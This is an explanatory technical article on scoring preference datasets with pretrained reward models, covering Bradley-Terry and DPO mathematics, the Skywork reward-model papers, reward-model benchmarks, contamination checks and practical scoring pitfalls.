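# Using Pretrained Reward Models to Score Preference Data: Label Quality, Inherited Biases and Scaled Reward Targets

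## Reward models, preference data and missing gold scores

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on judgments about which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning needs many judgments, and human judgments cost money. The usual substitute is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Some groups release their reward models publicly. One of these is Skywork-Reward, which was trained on human-labelled preference datasets, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a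 survey of the field. A developer can use such a model to score a dataset that nobody has rated, then train a new language model on the scores.

How far the developer can trust the result depends partly on what the score means, and standard reward model training does not fully determine that.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress before giving advice. If a rater picks the warmer reply, the result is a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

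To train a reward model on such pairs, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. As Lambert shows, writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into a function of the score gap alone:

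P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm reply is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the rater picked the warm reply and 1.31 if she picked the blunt one. The update to the model is also larger in the second case.

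Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, the probability at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. Scores of 12 and 11 therefore describe the pair as well as 2 and 1, or −5 and −6. This means that a positive score does not indicate a good response, and zero does not separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. If a reward model's scores average zero, it is because someone chose to center them there.

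The same freedom causes more trouble when two prompts are involved. Suppose a second prompt asks for a proof, and its two responses score 7.0 and 4.0. Subtracting 6 from both scores gives 1.0 and −2.0 and leaves every within-prompt prediction unchanged, but it moves the worse proof from above the warm reply's 2.0 to below it. The scores therefore can't show which of those two responses is the better piece of work. More generally, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization*, two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt imply identical preferences, so pairwise training cannot distinguish between them.

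In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this prompt-level variation in six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them from the Skywork family. The models scored HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people had rated for helpfulness. Between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in the models' scores lay between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. A developer who kept only the responses these models scored highest would partly be selecting for certain prompts, which the human ratings do not support.

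Subtracting each prompt's average score before pooling is the obvious remedy, but it made reward models worse at selecting helpful responses on the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do vary by prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six models to select the best-scoring 30 percent of responses. Mean helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, was between 3.20 and 3.33 for the selected responses, against 2.83 for a random draw. Subtracting prompt averages, which they estimated from separately generated responses, lowered the figure for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on pairs, had the largest drop. Its prompt averages evidently contain some information about quality, though the pairwise loss didn't guarantee that they would. The test covered 378 prompts, and the researchers detected no downstream difference in a preliminary experiment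 that fine-tuned models on the two kinds of filtered data.

Other training data can make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. If the model learns to match ratings as well as choices, a wrong offset for a prompt raises its loss. In matched experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that training on the correct average rating for each prompt improved the selected set by 0.118 points compared with using no such target, although accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (0.753 against 0.761). Raters could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons, and argues that they can even yield more consistent annotations because the quality gaps tend to be wider.

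Comparing two reward models requires a common scale as well as a common zero. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which reports results for 27 models, treats the scale as arbitrary up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, and concludes that average score gaps are not comparable across models. Strictly, this holds only for rankings, because the scale affects predicted probabilities. Doubling the scores of the two replies to 4.0 and 2.0 keeps the warm one ahead but raises its predicted chance of winning from 0.73 to 0.88, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on enough noisy human choices does have a correct scale to learn. In practice, few models can be relied on to learn it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained their models on labels that recorded only the winner, even for close calls,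 and had to rescale the outputs afterwards to get sensible probabilities. They also shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales every model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset, which makes the ranges match but does not make a gap of 0.1 mean the same thing in two models.

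### Gold scores, and why datasets lack them

A gold score is the score that a study treats as the truth. Some studies use ratings from people or from another judge the researchers trust, such as the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer. Others run a simulation in which a large reward model stands in for people, and the researchers define its scores as correct. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter model this way to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, did something similar at NVIDIA with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Both groups say they did this because human labels are expensive.

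A simulated gold score is available for every response at every step of training, whereas human ratings almost never are. This let Gao and colleagues observe over-optimization, in which the gold score rises and then falls while the policy (the language model in training) keeps improving on the smaller model's score. However, the experiment measures only agreement with a reward model. It can show which algorithm best optimizes a known target, which is what Sun and colleagues wanted to know, but it treats the 340-billion-parameter judge's scores as correct even where they are wrong.

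Ordinary preference datasets often lack a gold score in either sense. Sometimes annotators gave ratings, but the dataset doesn't include them. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce ratings to chosen and rejected labels, which makes a pair rated 5 and 2 look the same as a pair rated 5 and 4. It is unclear how much losing this information matters. Meta included the size of the preference in the reward model's training loss for its language model Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. This is one team's experience with training reward models, and it is weak evidence about training policies.

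In other cases no human rating exists because the responses are new. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had five language models of varying ability answer each one. They scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, sorted them by score, and kept only the rankings in which neighbouring scores were well apart. They used the sorted order as the target ranking, both for training and for measuring how well the trained models had recovered it. They could in principle have paid people to rank the five answers to every prompt. But Wu calls human feedback resource-intensive and hard to extend across domains, and a project that resamples its responses every time the policy changes would have to pay for new rankings each time.

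### From scores to a trained policy

Most methods for training a policy on preferences start from the same objective. The policy should earn high reward without moving far from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the policy's own starting point:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from that of the reference model π_ref. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

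The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. For the two replies scoring 2.0 and 1.0, the odds of the warm reply against the blunt one rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, when β is 1, and by a factor of roughly 22,000 when β is 0.1. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing because Z(x) absorbs it, so the lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter here. But doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so developers who train on reward-model scores must choose a multiplier for them, called the target scale.

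Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids it by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: beta times the log of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to that prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that involves the policy and no separate reward model:

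DPO loss = −log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between their implicit rewards grows. The weight falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to about 0.05 at a gap of 3, but it never reaches zero.

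This loss depends on which response won but not by how much, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one are treated the same. Repeated judgments would recover the strength of the preference. If 73 of 100 raters chose the warm reply, the DPO loss summed over their votes would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of 1, which matches the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores. But datasets seldom have 100 votes on a pair. And when a reward model labels the pairs by always marking the higher score as chosen, a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 produce the same label. Gao and colleagues labelled their synthetic pairs this way after trying to sample labels in proportion to the predicted probabilities, which gave noisier results. Sun and colleagues make this loss of information explicit with a framework that trains the gap in implicit reward to match a scaled gap in reward-model scores. DPO is the special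 case where the target gap is infinite.

### Three uses of a pretrained reward model

Haldar and colleagues used their reward model to label new responses. The model produced every preference in the resulting dataset, so there are no human choices to compare them with.

When a developer re-scores an existing dataset, the responses often already have human preference labels. The developer can keep those labels and use the reward model only for the score gap, or let the scores override the labels where the two conflict. The labels can also be used to check the scores, provided the reward model wasn't trained on them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used human labels this way, but one of the models they ran on HelpSteer2, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, had that dataset in its training data.

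In online training, the reward model scores responses while the policy is learning. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in the same book, describes a cycle in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the frozen reference model supplies the KL penalty, and an optimizer updates the policy on the combined signal before the next batch. Offline labels can be inspected before training starts, but online the policy shifts toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. The reward model therefore soon has to score text that its own earlier scores helped to produce.

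The two main alternatives to reward models for automatic feedback are language-model judges and verifiable rewards. A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Lambert traces this practice to the cost of preference data and says many now use it to build preference datasets, though such judges tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. In *Poolwise*, the difference was smaller. Two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, selected HelpSteer responses with mean ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, within the range of the six much smaller reward models. But the judges gave single-digit scores, and even after averaging ten scores per response, they tied on 27 and 36 percent of the pairs within a prompt, which is a problem for anyone who needs a score gap. Verifiable rewards don't use a preference model. Wu's examples are the accuracy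 and format rules behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and compilers for code. Where such a check exists, it tests the answer directly. Developers still use reward models and judges for prompts that have no such check, such as deciding which of two replies is kinder to someone dreading a presentation.

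## Choosing the reward model that will do the scoring

The reward model that scores a dataset reproduces preferences it learned from its own training data. Developers comparing candidate models should therefore find out who or what labelled that data before looking at benchmark scores. The company Skywork AI has documented two generations of reward models in enough detail for developers to check this.

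### Skywork-Reward and its 80,000 pairs

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) trained two reward models, of 8 and 27 billion parameters, on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. People had labelled roughly 14,000 of the pairs and GPT-4 another 8,500. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, had labelled the remaining 59,539, or 73 percent.

The ArmoRM pairs came from Magpie, a group of synthetic datasets in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues then selected pairs by the average score of the two responses, taking the top 30 percent in mathematics and in coding and the top 10 percent of everything else. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses above those of 70-billion-parameter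 ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the scores of responses by the weaker models, without searching for the best offset. This changed which pairs they selected, but not which response won within a pair, because the same model had written all five responses to a given prompt.

They compared the 80,000 selected pairs with two larger datasets on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which checks whether the better response in each of 2,985 pairs gets the higher score. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 after training on the selected pairs, 91.8 on the full pool of 378,000, and 86.9 on Preference 700K, a mixture assembled by another group. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8, 92.6 and 88.1. Discarding almost four-fifths of the pool therefore did not lower scores on this benchmark and may have helped a little.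 The larger gap to Preference 700K is harder to interpret because the two datasets differ in source as well as size. Most of the gap also comes from one category of difficult pairs, Chat Hard, where the smaller model scored 87.3 after training on the selected pairs and 67.3 after training on Preference 700K.

The RewardBench team then warned that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie subset might overlap with the benchmark. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the subset, had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. A script that checks for shared runs of seven or more words counted 5,402 contaminated prompts in the dataset. Version 0.2 removed 4,957 of them, leaving 445. Preference 700K had 15,349 contaminated prompts.

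Both retrained models scored higher on RewardBench, at 93.1 and 94.3, even though removing contaminated data should lower a benchmark score. Liu and colleagues guess that the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences in RewardBench. They also reached 96.8 with further filtering but did not release that model, partly because they could not tell whether the higher score came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

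### How Skywork-Reward-V2 curated 26 million pairs

For the second generation, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, kept 26 million, and used them to train eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Language models had written prompts or responses in over 99 percent of the pool. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

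The first stage of curation produced about a million pairs, starting from the version 0.2 dataset. Language models described each pair by its task category, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what qualities the user wanted, and how to judge the responses. Human annotators corrected the descriptions and labelled the pairs, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. Their labels formed a gold set for validation, while labels from language models formed a silver set for training. The team then repeated three steps for eight rounds:

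1. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
2. They searched the unlabelled pool for pairs resembling those the model got wrong or was unsure about. If the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
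3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each model and then combined the models.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept each remaining pair whose existing label agreed with the best reward model from the first stage, and used language models, again guided by human-labelled examples, to judge the rest. They also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone and used it in a second filter, which kept a pair only if its original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best first-stage model. For an experimental version of the largest Llama-based model, the team added training pairs from the 14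 million they had discarded, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

Anyone who re-scores an existing dataset must decide when a reward model should overrule a label. Liu and colleagues had people check samples of their new filter's decisions, and people agreed with 86 percent of the labels it kept and 92 percent of those it swapped. When the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward did the filtering, people agreed with 69 percent of the kept labels and 57 percent of the swaps, which means they judged more than two in five swaps wrong. The comparison probably favors the new filter somewhat, because it was trained on labels made under the team's own guidelines.

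### Was it the quality or the quantity?

The experiments on this question used an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data did not improve on the seed model. Over the eight rounds of the first stage, the average benchmark score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with uncurated data and from 71.0 to 79.0 with filtered data, even though the filtered pairs were a subset of the uncurated ones. Putting back some of the rejected pairs with their labels swapped raised the final score to 83.0. In the final training run, 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the total, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

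Human guidance accounted for much of the improvement. When the team filtered with a reward model and language models but no human-labelled examples, the score after eight rounds was only 74.2. In a separate single-round test, curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

How people labelled the pairs mattered too. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the seed model by 0.4 points, which could be noise because the subsets in this experiment differed by up to 0.6. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also saw the descriptions of each pair, and to 3.2 with the full protocol, which added search engines and other tools. Quick, unaided human labels may be little better than automatic ones.

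All these gains are in benchmark accuracy, and the curation favoured the kind of preference that benchmarks test. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues concede that the protocol may miss minority preferences. The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, and they don't cover the social biases discussed in a later section.

### RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

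By 2025 many models scored above 90 on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest. Guessing yields 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on pairs. A model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 80 percent of the time would score it above all three only 51 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

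The benchmark averages scores from six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response addresses the question) and ties. The ties category has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the ties score depends on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers.

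Suppose a reward model scores two correct answers, "red" and "green", at 3.0 and 2.5, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 1.0. The correct answers differ by 0.5 and "brown" is 1.5 below "green", so the model passes both tests. If "red" scored 5.0 and "green" 2.0, the ranking would still be right, but the gap between two equally good answers would be 3.0, while the gap between "green" and "brown" would be only 1.0. A policy trained to match those gaps would learn to strongly prefer "red" over "green". Doubling every score changes neither test's result, so Ties measures the relative size of the gaps but not their overall scale.

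RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. The responses in each pair differ in small details, such as a changed word that introduces a factual error. They match in style in the Normal split, but in the Hard split the wrong response has the better style, so a model biased toward length or formatting will do poorly there.

The scores below come from Liu and colleagues' V2 paper, except for LDL-Reward's Ties score, which Malik and colleagues report. All are percentages from 2025.

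| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Ties | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 45.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 34.0 | 74.4 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 70.1 |
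| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 86.5 |

The first two models score 94 or 95 on RewardBench but do worse than chance on the Hard split. The last model has the best averages, but INF-ORM scores five points higher on Ties, which matters to a developer who plans to train on score gaps. The two 8-billion-parameter V2 models were trained on the same pairs but differ by 16 points on the Hard split, so the choice of base model matters as well as the data.

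Small differences on one benchmark don't mean much. Retraining the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward on version 0.2 of its data raised its RewardBench score by 0.6 points but lowered its RM-Bench score from 71.8 to 64.7.

### What accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. If two reward models rank a policy's responses identically, but one gives scores from −2 to 2 and the other from −0.02 to 0.02, they are equally accurate. With the same beta, though, the second would barely change the policy. A larger target scale would fix that, but no single multiplier can correct a model that gives wide gaps on some prompts and almost none on others. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that both the accuracy of a reward model and the variance of its scores across a policy's responses to a prompt affect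 the results of reinforcement learning.

Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this is wrong for policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models. In the simplest case they analyse, training raises a response's logit (its unnormalized log-probability) at a rate equal to the response's current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. If the policy almost never writes a response, a reward model that overrates it therefore does little damage.

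Some reward model errors even help the policy learn. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre response with probability 0.30 and an excellent one with probability 0.01, and their scores are 0.2 and 0.9 above average. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.06 and the excellent one's at 0.009, so the policy shifts toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would speed up learning.

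Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how much harm each error does. The adjusted measures usually predicted results after reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients. It is also less reassuring for anyone labelling an offline dataset, because DPO trains on every pair in the dataset, however unlikely the policy is to write either response.

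A reward model may also rank a benchmark's responses well but the policy's own responses badly. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and from human writers, and many of the wrong ones contain errors that a model was told to insert. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality category, they found that reward models scored lower if all the wrong answers were natural mistakes. Samples from one policy are likely to differ in similarly natural ways, and by smaller amounts.

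The model that wrote a response can also influence its score. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given model family ranked that family's responses slightly higher than other reward models did. In a dataset with responses from several models, this bias may account for part of the score gap between two responses.

### From benchmark scores to better policies

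Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. For best-of-N selection, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The average quality of a reward model's picks across seven tasks, including mathematics and coding, correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. They also considered stronger generators, but so many of those models' responses were correct that the choice among them mattered little. The correlation therefore describes selection from a fairly weak model's responses.

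They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. These are six of the 17 runs:

| Reward model's base | Reward model's training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
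| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but scores above about 50 predicted almost nothing about PPO results when the reward model shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, results dropped, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. They conclude that developers should use a top reward model's recipe to train their own instead of using the released model.

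The best-of-16 responses came from the model that PPO started from. The Llama-based reward models chose well among those responses, so they could evidently rank the policy's initial output. The failure must have arisen as training changed the policy, and the experiment doesn't show how.

The policy and the reward model do not always need to come from the same model family. In the V2 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with their Llama-based 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy's average on four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 52.3, ahead of the official instruction-tuned version at 51.2. The prompts came from the same pool as the reward model's training data, which may have helped. With a Llama policy, the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward lowered the average from 33.2 to 31.6, even though it was also a Llama model, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B raised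 it to 38.2. The two reward models score almost the same on RewardBench, at 93.1 and 93.4.

Other groups have also found that a reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models (models that write out their judgments) that had similar benchmark results. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with the larger RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks even as its reward rose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better chat results. It also found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy toward longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length stable.

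A benchmark from the right domain may predict downstream results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise claims that its benchmark tracks results after both best-of-N selection and PPO more closely than other benchmarks do. Researchers who introduce a benchmark have an interest in showing that it predicts well, and the correlations depend on which downstream tasks they pick.

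Labelling a fixed dataset resembles best-of-N selection more than PPO, because the responses don't change while the reward model scores them. Benchmark accuracy should therefore be somewhat more useful for offline work than for PPO, but this is an inference from the setup, since none of these experiments trained a policy offline on the labels.

### A selection procedure

The first check is for contamination, meaning overlap between the reward model's training data and either the benchmarks or the developer's own dataset. Labels the model trained on can't be used to check its scores. Overlap happens easily with public data. For example, Preference 700K includes UltraFeedback and was also used in the first stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, so a developer who re-scores UltraFeedback with a V2 model is probably scoring some of the model's training pairs. If the training data is public, a search for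 shared word sequences will find most overlaps. The V2 team searched prompts for shared runs of 13 words, then searched prompts and responses for runs as short as five. Some matches are only common phrases (about 23 percent in their first search), so someone needs to read them. If the training data is not public, the safest test is to use prompts written after the model's release.

Next, the candidate should suit the domain. An average score isn't enough to judge this, because a model's scores can differ widely between categories. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 96.7 on safety in RewardBench 2 but 66.3 on precise instruction following. For questions with checkable answers, a reward model may be a poor choice. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the same model scored 80.0, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting. On coding, the scores were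 78.6 and 100.

The reward model should also suit the model that will generate the responses. To test this, a developer can sample several responses from that model for each of a few hundred prompts in the dataset, then check whether the reward model's top choice matches that of people or a trusted judge. The section on checking labels explains how to run this audit. The audit isn't enough for online training, since the Llama-based reward models passed a similar test and then failed under PPO. A short training run, evaluated on tasks that don't involve the reward model, would catch that kind of failure.

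Developers who want a second reward model, either to confirm the labels or to evaluate the trained policy, should check whether it shares a base model or training data with the first, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. When the V2 team combined the two original Skywork-Reward models to filter pairs, people agreed with 71 percent of the kept labels, compared with 72 percent for the larger model alone. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or very similar training data. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, was trained on Skywork's preference data, so it is not an independent check on Skywork's scores.

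The last thing to check is the licence. Liu and colleagues restricted the V2 pool to sources whose terms permit redistribution, but that covers only the training data. The released weights have their own terms, some of which come from the base model. For example, Malik and colleagues list Tulu 3 8B, which builds on Llama 3.1, under the Llama 3.1 Community License. A developer should read the licences of both the reward model and its base, especially for limits on commercial use and on training other models with the output.

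## Scoring responses and building preference pairs

A reward model gives each response one score, but methods such as DPO train on pairs. The usual way of turning scores into pairs was in use by 2024, when Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. According to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and marked the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The responses were on-policy, meaning they came from the model about to be trained.

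Later projects kept the recipe and varied the number of samples. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) follows it and cites SimPO as evidence that five samples are enough. *BEACON* (2025) used a Skywork reward model to score 16 samples per prompt in each round of DPO training and compared this with a method that starts with three samples and draws more only when more seem worthwhile.

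### Generating and scoring the responses

The responses can also come from several models, as in the dataset that Haldar and colleagues built from UltraFeedback prompts. They drew 4,000 prompts, removed duplicates, and split the rest into training, validation and test sets before generating responses. They left out the TruthfulQA prompts because TruthfulQA is a common benchmark. Their five generators differed in size, model family and sampling temperature (how random the sampling is). All five responded to 3,854 of the prompts, which gave 19,270 responses. The reward model scored each response separately.

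A reward model should receive text in the format it was trained on. Its chat template adds markers showing where each turn begins and ends, and these markers differ between model families. The developer should therefore apply the reward model's own template, even when the responses come from a model that uses another. The score usually comes from the model's state at the end of the text, so formatting mistakes there matter most. Typical ones are a missing end-of-turn marker, an extra marker that opens a new assistant turn, and padding that the software treats as text. Reproducing an example score from the model's documentation will catch most of these mistakes.

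Text can be cut off during generation or during scoring. Haldar and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 new tokens, and a response that reaches such a cap may stop mid-sentence. The scoring software may also have a length limit. If it cuts the end of a long conversation, the reward model scores an unfinished answer, and if it cuts the beginning, the prompt may be missing. Long responses are cut more often, so truncation can act as a hidden penalty on length. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, ran into this problem when annotating two fine-tuning datasets with a language model, and enlarged the model's context window to fit long conversations. The simplest safeguard is to record each response's token count and whether it reached either limit, then rescore or drop the affected responses.

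The developer should also record the reward model's exact version and the numerical precision of the run, because precision affects how many responses tie.

### Inspecting the scores

Across all 19,270 responses, the median score was 14.56, and the middle 90 percent ran from −4.61 to 36.00. The median gap between the best and worst response to a prompt was 17.93. The generators contributed very unequally to that gap:

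| Generator | Temperature | Mean score | Ranked best (%) | Ranked worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.25 | 18.67 | 31.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 17.58 | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 17.32 | 28.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.00 | 16.74 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.80 | 4.02 | 1.7 | 79.8 |

The smallest model wrote the worst response to about four prompts in five, and its mean score was almost 13 points below the next lowest. Pairing the best response with the worst would mostly teach a policy not to write like a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That may help a weak policy, but a stronger one would learn little from it. The score gaps between five samples from a single policy would normally be much smaller.

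These gaps are also too wide to imply realistic probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 17.93 means a rater would prefer the lower-scored response about once in 60 million comparisons. The section on scaled training targets covers the consequences.

Score ranges also differ between reward models from the same developer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 to score five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. Across prompts, the best response averaged −0.93 and the worst −8.54. Haldar and colleagues used different responses, but the difference between the two studies' scores is large enough to show that a score threshold chosen for one reward model shouldn't be copied to another.

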